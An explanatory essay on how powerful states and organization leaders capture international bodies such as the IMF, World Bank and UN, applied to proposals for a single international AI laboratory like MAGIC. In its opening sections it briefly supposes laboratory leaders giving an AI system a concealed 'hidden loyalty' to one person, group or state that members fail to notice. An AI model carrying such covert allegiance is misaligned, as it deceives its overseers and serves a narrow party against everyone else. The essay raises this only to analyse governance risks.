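# How powerful states capture international organizations, and what that means for a single international AI laboratory

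## What capture means, and what a single international AI laboratory would be

Some plans for safe AI would allow only one international laboratory to build the most advanced systems. Supporters hope this would end the race in which rival companies and states cut corners on safety to stay ahead. But because no one else could build such systems, it would matter a great deal whether the laboratory served all its member states, only the strongest of them, or the people who run it.

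Nobody has built a single international AI laboratory, so there is no direct evidence of whether powerful states would capture one. The closest evidence is the history of existing international organizations, such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank, the United Nations (UN), the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and what powerful states have gained from them. Interpreting that history requires some understanding of how these organizations work, and a definition of capture narrow enough to exclude things that merely look bad.

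### How an international organization works

Governments usually create an international organization by negotiating a treaty that sets out its purpose, its powers and how it makes decisions. A state joins by ratifying the treaty, and many treaties let members leave. The members meet in an assembly, often once a year and often with one vote each. An assembly of nearly two hundred states cannot run the organization from week to week, so a smaller governing board supervises the work, reviews the budget and, in many organizations, has a large say in who becomes the head. The IMF and the World Bank use weighted voting, in which members have unequal votes, usually based on how much money they contribute.

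The daily work falls to the secretariat, the permanent staff under a director-general or secretary-general. Staff must not take orders from governments. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids staff to seek or accept instructions from any government, and commits governments not to try to influence them. Money comes partly from assessed contributions, the dues that each member must pay under an agreed scale, and partly from voluntary contributions, many of which are earmarked, meaning that the donor ties them to a chosen purpose.

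An international organization has no territory, army or taxpayers. Its headquarters are in a host state, and it relies on its members for money, experts, information and enforcement. A dominant member is a state whose money, technology or power the organization cannot easily do without. The term does not imply that the state behaves badly.

### What counts as capture

Capture happens when an organization acts for one member or for its own leaders, against its stated purpose or rules, in ways the other members did not agree to. Suppose an international AI laboratory trains a new system, and an official from one member state persuades an engineer to hand over a copy of the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the system. Handing over the weights would be capture because it benefits one state, breaks the laboratory's rules,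 and happens without the other members' agreement.

Much of what people complain about in international organizations is not capture. One example is formal influence, which is power that the founding treaty grants openly, such as a larger vote or a veto. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can block a resolution alone, and they have used the veto to shield themselves and their friends. This may be disgraceful, but the Charter allows it, and every other member ratified the Charter.

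Ordinary bargaining is also different from capture. In 1990 China and India were still outside the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Richer countries agreed to a fund that would help developing countries pay for substitutes, and China and India then joined. The two countries used their leverage, but everybody could see the terms, and the deal made the treaty work better.

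Sometimes an organization just does its job badly. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010 through poor sanitation at one of their camps, and thousands of people died. No member state wanted that or gained from it. The UN's response is harder to classify, because it took almost six years to admit any part in the outbreak, and the delay protected the organization and its leaders.

Informal influence is power used outside the written rules, such as private pressure on staff or a threat to leave. It may or may not be part of a capture. An ambassador who phones the head of an agency about a late report may be helping every member. The call becomes part of a capture only if it gets the agency to bend its rules or purpose for the caller's benefit without the other members' agreement.

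Agreement is the hardest part of the definition to apply. Small states sometimes sign a treaty knowing that a large state will pressure the organization's staff, and they don't object afterwards because they would rather have a biased organization than none. Whether their silence counts as agreement is debatable, and some of the historical cases are capture only if it does not.

A director-general and a few close colleagues can also capture an organization, as a state can, and run it for their own benefit by hiding mistakes, giving jobs to loyal people or holding on to office. In most organizations the damage is limited, because the members control the money and the leaders control little that is valuable outside the organization.

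A monopoly laboratory, meaning an international body with the sole right to develop AI beyond a set level, would not have that ceiling. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) lists as a drawback that a successful global AI project could become powerful compared with a single signatory state. The laboratory's leaders might also give a system a hidden loyalty, a concealed disposition to serve one person, group or state, possibly without any member noticing. In *The Oligarch Control Problem* (2025), the futurist David Wood, who blogs as dw2, argues that this can go wrong even if the few people in control of very capable AI are not bad people. He argues that once the stakes are high, their incentives are enough to make them put their own security first, and that any leverage over them has to exist before the technology arrives. Wood is writing about private owners, but his argument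 applies to officials with little change.

Protecting an organization from powerful states can make it more vulnerable to its own leaders, and vice versa. A secretariat with its own income, long contracts and a strong head can refuse a powerful government's demands, but it can also refuse everyone else's. If the governing board supervises the head closely, the leaders have less room to serve themselves, but whichever member dominates the board has more. Anyone designing a monopoly laboratory has to compromise between these two protections.

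### The MAGIC proposal

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, October 2023) is an early and unusually explicit design for an institution that would be the only one in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Under some other proposals, inspectors would test a system after a company had trained it. Hausenloy and colleagues think that is too late, because a system can improve rapidly during training. They argue for a monopoly so that overseers can watch the training itself and abort it.

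The monopoly would depend on a moratorium everywhere else. Member states would order cloud-computing companies to block any training run above a set amount of computation, and would monitor one another's enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. That is a tenth of the level at which the European Union's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as a "systemic risk", so the monopoly would cover the kinds of systems that companies already sell. Members would also track advanced chips, and would deny those chips and chipmaking equipment to states that stayed outside or broke the rules. Narrow AI, built for one field such as medical imaging or fraud detection, would remain unrestricted.

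Because better algorithms let developers do more with less computation, the limit would have to come down over time. Hausenloy and colleagues accept this as a technical weakness of the scheme. It is also a political weakness, because whoever sets the limit decides how much of the world's AI industry falls under the monopoly. A state with large AI companies would care very much where the limit is set.

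Inside the laboratory, researchers would start with models about as capable as the best of 2023 and try to make versions that are provably safe. They would move on to stronger systems only after succeeding, and otherwise stop and wait. Security would resemble that of a nuclear weapons programme. The plan calls for:

- computers with no connection to the internet
- scientists who work in separate compartments, under background checks and "lifestyle monitoring"
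- secrecy agreements with prison for those who break them
- contracts that bar departing staff from similar work elsewhere

The site should be politically and geographically neutral. Hausenloy and colleagues give only one example, Singapore, for its technical expertise, stability and good relations with both the United States and China. They also allow for a variant with a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories.

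Any state could join, and members would share the benefits equitably, beginning with scientific results such as new medicines. Because openness to all members conflicts with security, Hausenloy and colleagues propose broad participation in the moratorium but much narrower access to the most advanced research. They would select researchers for expertise, screen them for conflicts of interest and security risks, and seek international representation as far as possible.

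The proposal leaves out nearly everything that bears on capture. It has no voting rules, and it does not settle who appoints the head of MAGIC, for how long, or who could dismiss them. It mentions audits only for training runs outside the laboratory, or as the task of a separate body that might exist alongside it, and gives nobody the job of auditing MAGIC. The paper is short, sets aside political feasibility and detailed legislation, and presents its plan as one possible scenario. The omissions do not reflect a considered view that such rules are unnecessary.

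Still, the measures that Hausenloy and colleagues do specify make the missing parts more pressing, because each measure has a sound security reason but also makes capture harder to detect. Most member states would have no scientist in the most sensitive compartments. An employee who saw one government getting special treatment would risk prison by reporting it and could not take a similar job elsewhere. With no rival laboratory, outsiders would have nothing to compare with MAGIC's account of its own systems.

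The security might not hold against states. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, as proof that about 130,000 people can keep a secret. They kept it from the public, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

### Related plans, and what has changed since

MAGIC was one of several such proposals. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the plans published from 2023 onwards and found that they commonly set two thresholds. Developers face regulation above the lower one, and only a central international institution may build above the higher one. Tolga Bilge's plan would give a Joint AI Safety Laboratory a monopoly above 10²³ operations. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank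 CIGI, would reserve development above a "tolerable" level of risk for a joint laboratory, without fixing a number. Both plans add a ceiling that even the laboratory may not exceed, which Bilge puts at 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The ceiling was presumably meant to prevent accidents, but it would also limit what anyone could gain by capturing the laboratory.

*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti, Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, is a similar plan, but later and longer. Its first phase is a set of national measures to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) for 20 years. International institutions would then keep the prohibition from collapsing under rivalry between states, and a scientific programme for AI that stays under human control would follow. The plan's joint laboratory is the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD).

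Neither MAGIC nor GUARD appears to have been revised since, but the campaign around them has shifted toward a ban. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) calls for an international prohibition, with export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against anyone who defies it. It does not mention a joint laboratory, although Miotti helped write both plans. The draft agreement in *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is also a ban, and it acknowledges a right to conduct narrow cyber and military operations, as a last resort, against facilities that develop superintelligence. A ban would leave no laboratory to capture, but a powerful state could still capture whoever carries out the inspections.

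Other work published in 2026 still discusses a joint project. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* treats one as a possible way to end a temporary halt, and Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* comes with a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats monopoly plans as successors to the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, and expects them to face some of the same obstacles.

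### Channels of influence

A captor needs some hold on the organization, and in the history of existing bodies the same few recur.

- Money: a state that pays much of the budget, or earmarks what it gives, can feed the work it likes and starve the rest.
- Exit: a dominant member can threaten to walk out, and the threat may be enough to change what the staff dare to do.
- Posts: governments push their own nationals into senior jobs, and an official who hopes for a career back home has a reason to keep the capital happy.
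- Location: the host state controls the ground, the visas, the electricity and the cables, which would make Singapore a power in MAGIC whatever its vote.
- Information: an organization that cannot find things out for itself depends on members that can, and they choose what to pass on and what to ask in return.
- Mixed mandates: when one body has two jobs that conflict, a member or a director can use one to bend the other, and *Taking control* (2023), which Miotti wrote with Akash Wasil, would have MAGIC both build advanced AI and stop everyone else from building it illegally.

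## IMF and World Bank loans that follow the interests of large shareholders

Loans are a good place to start looking for capture because outsiders can compare their dates, recipients and terms. The IMF lends to governments that are struggling to pay for imports or service their debts. The World Bank lends for development, funding either particular projects or a government's general budget. Both attach conditions to much of this money. A government in trouble may want a loan badly, and the states with the most votes at the IMF and World Bank often want something from that government. Since the 1980s, economists and political scientists have been trying to find out how often governments trade such favors for loans.

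### Who has the votes

Every IMF member has a quota, which roughly follows the size of its economy. According to the IMF (2026), the quota determines how much a member must pay in and most of its voting power, and guides how much it can borrow. A member gets one vote for each 100,000 special drawing rights of quota. The special drawing right is the IMF's unit of account and is worth somewhat more than a dollar. Under a reform agreed in 2008, the IMF also divides "basic votes", 5.502% of the total, equally among all members, which gives each about 1,450. Tuvalu has 1,477 votes, nearly all of them basic votes, while the United States has 831,394.

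The World Bank's main lending arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), allocates votes much as the IMF does, with one vote per share of capital and basic votes of 5.55%, according to the World Bank's *Allocation of Votes by Organization*. The percentages below come from the IMF's annual report (2025) and the World Bank's *Subscriptions and Voting Power of Member Countries*.

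| Member | IMF votes, April 2025 (%) | World Bank (IBRD) votes, April 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.49 | 15.98 |
| Japan | 6.14 | 6.88 |
| China | 6.08 | 5.75 |
| Germany | 5.31 | 4.09 |
| France | 4.03 | 3.75 |
| United Kingdom | 4.03 | 3.75 |

The power that a voting share gives a member depends on the majority required. The IMF approves loans by simple majority, but major decisions need 70% or 85% of the vote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2022), a briefing for the US Congress. The World Bank needs 50% to approve a project and 85% to amend its founding treaty. Any member with more than 15% can therefore block an amendment alone. Only the United States has that much at the IBRD (Congressional Research Service, 2024), and the same is true at the IMF. Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Italy have a combined 16.4%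 at the IMF, so they could block decisions that need 85% if they all voted together. At the World Bank, they would fall just short of the share needed to block an amendment.

The United States has kept its veto through large changes in the world economy. China produced 3.6% of world output in 2000 and 17.7% in 2024, yet it has about 6% of the votes. The United States also has a smaller share of the votes than of the world economy, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), it chose to let its share fall so that new members could join and it would pay less, while staying above the threshold that protects its veto. The IMF's 2010 agreement to realign quotas took years to come into force, in large part because the US government debated it internally for five years, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding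 IMF Quota Reform*. The quota increase now awaiting approval by Congress would not change any member's voting share.

The formal American veto covers changes to the rules of the IMF and the World Bank, not their loans. The United States cannot approve or block a loan by itself. Even with Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom, it has only 36% of the votes at the IMF. So if loans follow American interests, the voting rules can't be the whole explanation.

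### Why researchers look at the Security Council

Countries friendly with the United States tend to get more from both the IMF and the World Bank. This is weak evidence of favouritism, because these countries differ from unfriendly ones in many other ways. Their officials may have trained at the same universities as the staff who assess them, or their governments may already want the reforms that the lender recommends. To isolate favouritism, a researcher needs something that temporarily makes a country politically valuable without changing its economy.

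Ten of the UN Security Council's fifteen members hold temporary seats. They serve two-year terms and can't be re-elected straight away. A resolution needs nine votes and no veto, so the United States, France and the United Kingdom, all large shareholders in the IMF and World Bank, need six more votes even when they vote together. They may want more than nine, since a large majority makes sanctions or a war easier to defend at home.

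Researchers compare the years when a country had a seat on the Council with the years when it did not. They remove the effects of events that affected all countries, such as a world recession, and adjust for the country's own economic and political circumstances. If lending still rises during the term, need is a poor explanation, because the country had no greater need for a dam in the year it joined than in the year before.

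*Development aid and international politics* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2009) covers 157 countries from 1970 to 2004. Temporary members of the UN Security Council received more World Bank projects, even after adjusting for economic and political factors and for region, country and year, but their loans were no larger. In a parallel study of the IMF, the same researchers found that temporary members also received more money from it.

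*The Costs of Favoritism* (Dreher, Klasen and colleagues 2010) describes selection for temporary UN Security Council seats as "largely idiosyncratic", though it is not random. African countries usually take turns, which comes closest to a natural experiment. In Latin America and Asia, countries compete for the seats, and large ones such as Brazil and Japan win most often. Comparing lending to the same country in years on and off the Council controls for lasting traits such as size, but not for an ambitious new government that campaigns for a seat and a bigger lending programme in the same few years.

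Another, more innocent explanation is that a seat on any important international body brings a government attention, contacts and experience in asking for things. Some evidence supports this. Kaja and Werker found that developing countries receive more money from the World Bank while they sit on its executive board, where they have no votes on war or sanctions to trade for loans. This is also favouritism, but small members benefit from it too. If prominence were the only reason, though, the way a temporary member of the Security Council votes should not affect how much it receives.

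### The "dirty work" hypothesis

How temporary members of the UN Security Council vote does seem to matter. Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2018), in *Buying Votes and International Organizations*, collected all 36,460 votes cast in the Council from 1946 to 2015 on 2,524 proposed resolutions, including those that failed. They used the votes from 1960 onwards to study aid and loans. Temporary members that voted with the United States received more American aid and larger IMF loans than other countries, while those that voted against it got neither benefit.

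This may also help explain the result on loan size. If the United States wants to buy votes, it is odd that it would arrange extra World Bank projects but not larger loans, although an extra project of ordinary size is still worth having. Studies of membership alone may dilute the effect by mixing supporters with opponents. A powerful government may also find it easier to move a project up the queue than to inflate a budget that engineers and economists have already worked out. No one has shown that either explanation is right.

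Dreher and Lang mainly wanted to know why a government would work through the IMF when it has its own aid budget. Their answer builds on the economist Roland Vaubel's 1986 idea that governments use international organizations for "dirty work". Voters notice when their government gives money to a regime they dislike, but they are much less likely to blame it for an IMF loan, because most people think the IMF is independent. They therefore expect a government to reward its popular friends directly and its unpopular ones through the IMF.

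The theory makes a prediction that could easily have proved false. Dreher and colleagues measured how close each country was to the United States by its votes in the UN General Assembly before it joined the Security Council. Among members that then voted with the United States in the Council, they found that close allies received American aid, while more distant states received IMF loans. World Bank loans followed the same pattern as IMF loans. Neither prominence nor economic need seems likely to explain this difference.

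The paper opens with Russia, which fits the theory less well than the statistics do. American aid to Russia was $1 billion in 1993 and $2.5 billion in 1994, then came under attack in Congress and fell to about half a billion a year. Meanwhile the IMF approved a loan of $6 billion in 1995, raised it to more than $10 billion the next year, and approved $18 billion in 1998. Support shifted from American aid to IMF loans, but little was hidden. President Clinton said publicly that he strongly supported the IMF loan, and President Yeltsin said that he had needed the French, German and British leaders as well. Russia is also a permanent member of the Council, so the episode is not evidence about buying the votes of temporary members.

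A more serious problem is that governments choose how they vote, unlike whether they get a Council seat. Suppose a country elects a pro-Western government that votes with the United States and also wants an IMF programme for its own reasons. Its agreement with the United States and its IMF borrowing would rise together without any deal. Votes show more clearly what a large shareholder might be paying for, but they are weaker evidence of a deal than Council seats.

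If deals of this kind take place, they are probably exceptions. Dreher and colleagues argue that the IMF is useful for dirty work only as long as people trust it, and a government that interfered with every loan would destroy that trust. Their theory therefore predicts that most loans go where they are needed. Other research also finds that lending and aid through international organizations are generally less political than what governments give directly. The theory explains this pattern, but it also allows for interference when none is visible, which is a reason to be a little wary of it.

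Whether the deals count as capture depends on whether the IMF's other members agreed to them. Lending to a country because of how it voted on a war is plainly outside the IMF's purpose of monetary stability. Yet the members have delegated lending to an executive board, and the board approves the loans. The directors from uninvolved countries agree only to the loan and its economic terms, not to the side bargain, which they may know nothing about. On that reading, the deals are capture.

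### Easier conditions without any phone calls

A lender can also favour a country by attaching fewer conditions to its loan. Conditions are the reforms that a borrower must carry out to get the money, such as cutting a subsidy or passing a banking law, and governments often resent them. In a 2015 study of the IMF, Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland found that temporary members of the Security Council received 30% fewer conditions than other borrowers. Dreher and Jensen had earlier found that countries that voted with the United States in the General Assembly also received fewer conditions, especially before elections.

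For a long time nobody could run the same test on the World Bank, because it did not publish the conditions of individual loans. Clark and Dolan (2020), in *Pleasing the Principal*, got the data through an access-to-information request, and the Bank has since released it. It covers budget-support loans from 2005 to October 2018, which make up about a quarter of the Bank's lending. The borrower has to meet the main conditions before the board will approve the loan. Clark and Dolan counted those conditions and the policy areas they touched.

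They measured how far each country's voting record in the General Assembly was from that of the United States, and compared that distance with the country's own usual distance. When a country moved away from the United States by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation in the data, it received about 5% more loan conditions, covering about 10% more policy areas. Moving from the closest position in the data to the most distant adds 30% to the number of conditions and about 60% to the number of policy areas. For a loan that would otherwise carry seven or eight conditions, 30% is about two more. Few governments ever move that far, so the usual effect is a fraction of a condition.

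Conditions for countries closer to the United States also tended to use words like "published" and "management", while those for more distant countries more often used "law" and "budget", and publishing a plan is generally easier than changing a law.

Clark and Dolan's own checks show that their result on the number of policy areas is more reliable than their result on the number of conditions. Many poor countries lack complete economic statistics, so Clark and Dolan filled the gaps with estimates. When they instead dropped every incomplete record, which removed over 40% of the data, the link with the number of policy areas remained statistically significant, but the link with the number of conditions did not. The same thing happened when they adjusted for each year separately. The link with the number of conditions did hold under a second method of filling the gaps and in a simpler analysis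 that needed no filling.

Their use of General Assembly votes is also open to question. Dreher and Klasen's group had warned that these votes are a poor guide to political favour, because a country that votes with the United States may also be one where the Bank finds it easy to work. Comparing each country with itself over time reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A government that moves closer to Washington may turn towards market reforms in the same year, and the Bank might then sensibly ask less of it. American aid, another common measure of friendship with the United States, had no relation to the Bank's conditions.

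The most surprising result is that a Security Council seat made no difference to World Bank conditions. Part of the reason may be that governments save their bargaining power for the IMF, which sets harder conditions. An official who had represented the United States on both boards told Clark and Dolan that ambassadors sometimes got in touch about a pending IMF agreement, but the official remembered no country asking for easier terms at the World Bank. This does not explain why Clark and Dolan also found no effect for the 60% of these World Bank loans that went to countries without an active IMF programme.

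They concluded that the bias comes from the World Bank's own staff. The people they interviewed did not think staff would deliberately remove conditions for a friend of the United States, but found it plausible that staff would hurry such a loan along, and a faster loan has room for fewer reforms. Other work on the Bank fits this account. Kilby found that staff spend less time preparing projects for politically important countries, and Kersting and Kilby found that loans pay out faster before elections in countries aligned with the United States.

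Clark and Dolan give two reasons why staff might behave this way, and think both could apply. The first is that staff want to protect the Bank's funding and their own careers. The World Bank's arm for the poorest countries, the International Development Association, depends on donors' pledges every three years, and a former American director told Clark and Dolan that Congress took "an especially dim view" of budget-support loans. Staff can point to tough conditions on unfriendly countries when senators are sceptical. The second is that staff may see the world as American officials do. The Bank is in Washington, by custom has an American president, and meets US officials regularly. From 2006 to 2015, Americans made up a quarter of its staff, while Indians, the next largest group, made up 6%.

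The interview evidence is weaker than the statistical evidence. Clark and Dolan held the interviews after they had their results, and officials have reasons not to remember improper requests. If this account is right, a rule like Article 100 of the UN Charter would not prevent the problem, because no government is instructing officials. Staff at a monopoly laboratory might choose research that suits the member paying for the computers, or give that member's officials the benefit of the doubt about access, without being asked.

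Outsiders would also find it hard to detect such a bias at an AI laboratory. The bias at the World Bank is small and spread over hundreds of loans, and two researchers could measure it only because they had the terms of every loan. If a laboratory operated under the secrecy that Hausenloy and colleagues propose, outsiders would have no comparable record.

### Do the favoured projects turn out worse?

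Dreher, Klasen and colleagues used the World Bank's own ratings of more than 8,000 completed projects to test whether projects turned out worse if they were approved while the country sat on the Security Council or the World Bank's board. Staff rate each project after it ends, and an independent evaluation group, which reports to the executive board and not to management, audits a share of them.

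On average, World Bank projects for Council members were no more likely to get a bad rating, but projects for members with a lot of short-term debt were. In a stable economy, a project that the Bank approved for political reasons may still be a decent school or road, and the staff who build it may not know or care why the Bank funded it. A country close to a debt crisis is less able to absorb a badly chosen project.

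The finding depends on the ratings being accurate, and Dreher and colleagues give several reasons to trust them. Staff move around so often that the person who rates a project is rarely the one who started it. Careers depend more on getting projects approved than on how they turn out, so staff gain little from inflating a score, and doing so risks an audit. From 1975 to 2006 the evaluation group audited about 35% of projects, and the share rated satisfactory was 73% for both audited and unaudited projects.

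Later work by Kilby and Michaelowa gives some reason for doubt. They found in 2019 that the Bank's performance ratings themselves tend to favour politically important countries. If so, some favoured projects may have been worse, with higher ratings hiding the difference. The agreement between audited and unaudited projects does not rule this out, because auditors work for the Bank and choose projects partly for their political importance.

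Even perfect ratings would not measure the harm to countries that lose funding to Council members. A well-built dam in a country with a Council seat does nothing for the country that would otherwise have received the money.

### Other powerful members, and China

Most of this research is about the United States, but studies of other Western powers have also found signs of influence. Dreher and Lang's group found similar results for France and the United Kingdom. Stone found that the IMF enforced its conditions less strictly on African countries with close ties to their former European rulers. Broader work on IMF lending suggests that the largest Western economies influence it as a group. The evidence of European influence is weaker at the World Bank. Clark and Dolan did not find that former colonies received easier conditions when their former ruler held the presidency of the European Union,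 though this is a rather weak test.

Dreher and colleagues found no sign that China or Russia bought votes with loans. Their data run from 1960 to 2015, but the People's Republic of China took over China's seat at the IMF only in 1980, and Russia joined after the Cold War. Neither has had the votes, the headquarters or the share of staff that the United States has, so the finding doesn't show that they would hold back if they had that influence.

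China has reportedly used the influence it has had at the World Bank. According to the Congressional Research Service, in the past decade Chinese officials reportedly pressed Bank employees from Taiwan to get passports from the People's Republic, blocked a Bank report that recommended reform of China's state-owned companies, and pressed Bank officials to improve China's place in the *Doing Business* ranking. None of these actions required a large share of the vote. It would be unwise to compare China's record with that of the United States on this basis, because the evidence about China is a few specific allegations, while the evidence about the United States is a pattern across thousands of loans, with almost no one named as responsible.

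China has another source of influence because it lends a great deal of money itself. Hernandez found that the World Bank attaches fewer conditions to loans for African countries that also receive Chinese aid, presumably because a borrower with another offer can refuse the Bank's terms. China also led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has 26.4% of the votes. That bank's communications director, a Canadian, resigned in 2023 and alleged that the Chinese Communist Party dominated it. Canada has suspended its participation.

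Competition from other lenders gives borrowers some protection. A government that finds the World Bank's terms unfair can seek a loan from China instead, and the Bank's staff know this. Members of a laboratory designed as a monopoly would have no such alternative, because a member that thought it was getting less than its share of the results could not go to another laboratory.

China also borrows from the World Bank, and as a borrower it has come under pressure from the United States. In 2016 its income per person passed the level at which the Bank starts to discuss an end to borrowing. Under a 2018 agreement among members, the borrower decides when to stop, but in 2021 Congress passed a law requiring American representatives to work for an early end. As late as June 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that China had given no sign of considering it. By October the US Treasury Secretary,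 Scott Bessent, was calling the planned end of World Bank lending to China "an important milestone", according to IANS in *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'* (2026). The United States, the Bank's largest shareholder, had wanted this for years, partly because of its rivalry with China. The Bank's own income threshold also points towards ending the loans, and China has $3.5 trillion in foreign reserves.

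## Unpaid dues and withdrawal at the United Nations, UNESCO and the WHO

Every member has one vote in the UN General Assembly, which approves the UN's budget, whereas at the IMF and the World Bank a state that pays more gets more votes. The United States pays 22% of the UN's regular budget, about $759 million in 2026, while the 28 members on the lowest rate pay $34,504 each, according to *Leveraging US Funding and Influence for Reform in the United Nations* (Schaefer, 2026), testimony to Congress by a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The other members can easily outvote the United States on how to spend its money, so it has often used its payments as leverage.

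### How a large payer gains leverage

The mildest method is to pay late. The UN has small reserves, so when the United States, its largest payer, waits until autumn, managers have to freeze hiring and postpone projects long before the money arrives. It is hard to prove that a delay is deliberate, because the American budget year starts in October, nine months after the UN's. The Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026) also traces part of the lateness to the Reagan administration, whose withholdings left the State Department paying on a deferred basis.

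A government can also set conditions for paying its dues, or withhold the part that would fund work it dislikes. The United States has held back about $153.4 million in what it calls "policy-based withholdings", including money for the Human Rights Council and the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*.

Earmarking gives a donor leverage without breaking any rule. In 2024 the United States paid the UN system $3.2 billion in dues and $11 billion in voluntary contributions, by Schaefer's figures, and it supplied more than half of all government funding for the UN's refugee, migration and food agencies. A donor can stop voluntary payments at any time and choose which parts of the UN to fund. For example, the United States pledged $2 billion for humanitarian relief in 2026 while leaving its dues unpaid, as Devex's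 *US funding pledge insufficient to avert UN financial woes* reported.

An agency can refuse money that comes with conditions, but people may die without the aid. Tom Fletcher, the UN's humanitarian chief, said in April that he would turn down American money that came with an expanded ban on support for abortion care, even though the money could save millions of lives, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Official Would Reject US Funds with Discriminatory Conditions* (2026). He was talking about conditions that might apply to future grants.

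A member's strongest threat is to leave. Many organizations require a year or two of notice, which gives both sides time to bargain. Once a member has left, it has no vote and no dues to withhold, though it can still offer to return.

### The penalty for not paying

Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member loses its General Assembly vote when its arrears reach the amount it was due to pay over the previous two full years. American dues for the regular and peacekeeping budgets come to about $2.2 billion a year, so the United States would lose its vote if its arrears reached a limit above $4 billion. At the end of April 2026 it owed about $4.3 billion. In September it paid $827 million, and a UN spokesman said the country was no longer at risk of losing its vote in 2027, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026).

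A member can therefore stay almost two years behind indefinitely if it pays enough each year to remain under the limit. The UN charges no interest on the debt. The Assembly can also waive the penalty for members that cannot pay, as it did for Bolivia and São Tomé and Príncipe in 2025.

Losing its vote in the General Assembly would embarrass the United States but do it little harm, because Article 19 does not affect its veto in the Security Council. Schaefer, who wants Congress to use unpaid dues as leverage, calls the loss of the Assembly vote "not ideal" and points out that the country could still protect its interests in the Security Council, the more important body. Small states have no veto, so the penalty is weakest against the members whose arrears do the most damage.

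### What earlier threats bought

Congress has used funding to win changes at the UN. In 1985 it passed the Kassebaum–Solomon amendment, which would have cut the American share of the regular budget to 20% unless large payers got a greater say in the budget. The General Assembly then adopted a consensus-based budget process, according to the Congressional Research Service. The United States still had only one vote, but it could now hold up a budget that most members supported.

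By the late 1990s the United States was again close to losing its vote in the General Assembly. Under the Helms–Biden law of 1999, it offered to pay $926 million of arrears in instalments if the UN met a list of conditions, which was open bargaining rather than capture. The Assembly lowered the top rate for the regular budget from 25% to 22% and reduced the American share of peacekeeping costs. Other members had to pay more, and the media owner Ted Turner gave $34 million to cover the gap in the first year.

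The dispute over peacekeeping continued after the deal. A 1994 law caps American payments at 25% of the peacekeeping budget, but the UN currently charges the United States 26.15%, so the debt grows even when the country pays the maximum the law allows.

Leaving has produced more mixed results. The International Labour Organization (ILO) gives separate votes to governments, employers and trade unions. The United States gave notice in 1975, complaining that communist governments controlled their supposedly independent employer and union delegates, that the ILO condemned some countries without investigation while ignoring abuses in others, and that the Arab–Israeli conflict was crowding out labour issues. It left in 1977, and the ILO lost a quarter of its budget and cut staff. The ILO also introduced secret ballots and criticized Czechoslovakia over trade union rights. The United States returned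 in 1980, saying that the organization had improved. This is about as good a result as any departure has had, and it helped that Western employers and unions inside the ILO wanted many of the same changes.

The United States left UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, at the end of 1984 over bad management and plans for a new "information order" that it considered a threat to the free press. Britain followed a year later. UNESCO got a new director-general in 1987 and dropped the parts of the plan that had caused the most offence, but the United States stayed away until 2003.

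A second dispute at UNESCO turned out worse for both sides. American law forbids funding any UN body that admits the Palestinians as a full member. UNESCO's members knew this when they voted 107 to 14 in 2011 to admit Palestine, which is still a member. The United States stopped paying, lost its UNESCO vote in 2013, and left again at the end of 2018. It rejoined in 2023, partly out of concern about Chinese influence. In July 2025 it announced a third departure, which takes effect on 31 December 2026.

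### The UN's cash crisis of 2026

Member states owed the UN a record $1.57 billion in regular-budget dues at the start of 2026. The UN had borrowed $250 million from a reserve fund to meet its September 2025 payroll, then more from a special account and from closed war-crimes tribunals, as the financial controller Jose Navarro recounts in *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026). In January 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse".

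At the spring briefing on 7 May, the UN's top management official, Catherine Pollard, told members the cash would last until mid-August. The regular budget for the year was $3.45 billion. The United States owed $2.04 billion, more than two and a half years of its dues, according to the United Nations' *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time* (2026). China owed $429 million and Japan $152 million. China paid the rest of its regular dues later in the year.

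A UN rule made the shortage worse. At the end of each budget period, the UN had to deduct unspent money from members' future dues, even if the money was unspent only because a member had not paid.

Suppose that the budget is $100 a year, and that one large member owes $22 of it and the others owe $78. The large member pays nothing, so the UN can spend only $78. The other $22 counts as unspent, and the UN has to give it back. The members that paid get $17 off their next bill, and the one that didn't pay gets $5 off as well. If the large member keeps refusing to pay, the budget runs down like this:

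| Year | Discount from the year before | Cash the UN collects | Budget left unspent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $78 | $22 |
| 2 | $22 | $61 | $39 |
| 3 | $39 | $47 | $53 |

A member that owes 22% of the dues and pays nothing would cut the UN's cash by more than half by the third year. The real decline was slower because the United States usually paid something. Without a change to the budget rule, the UN would still have had to refund $420 million from the regular budget in January 2027, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026), and about $1.3 billion during 2027 once peacekeeping is included.

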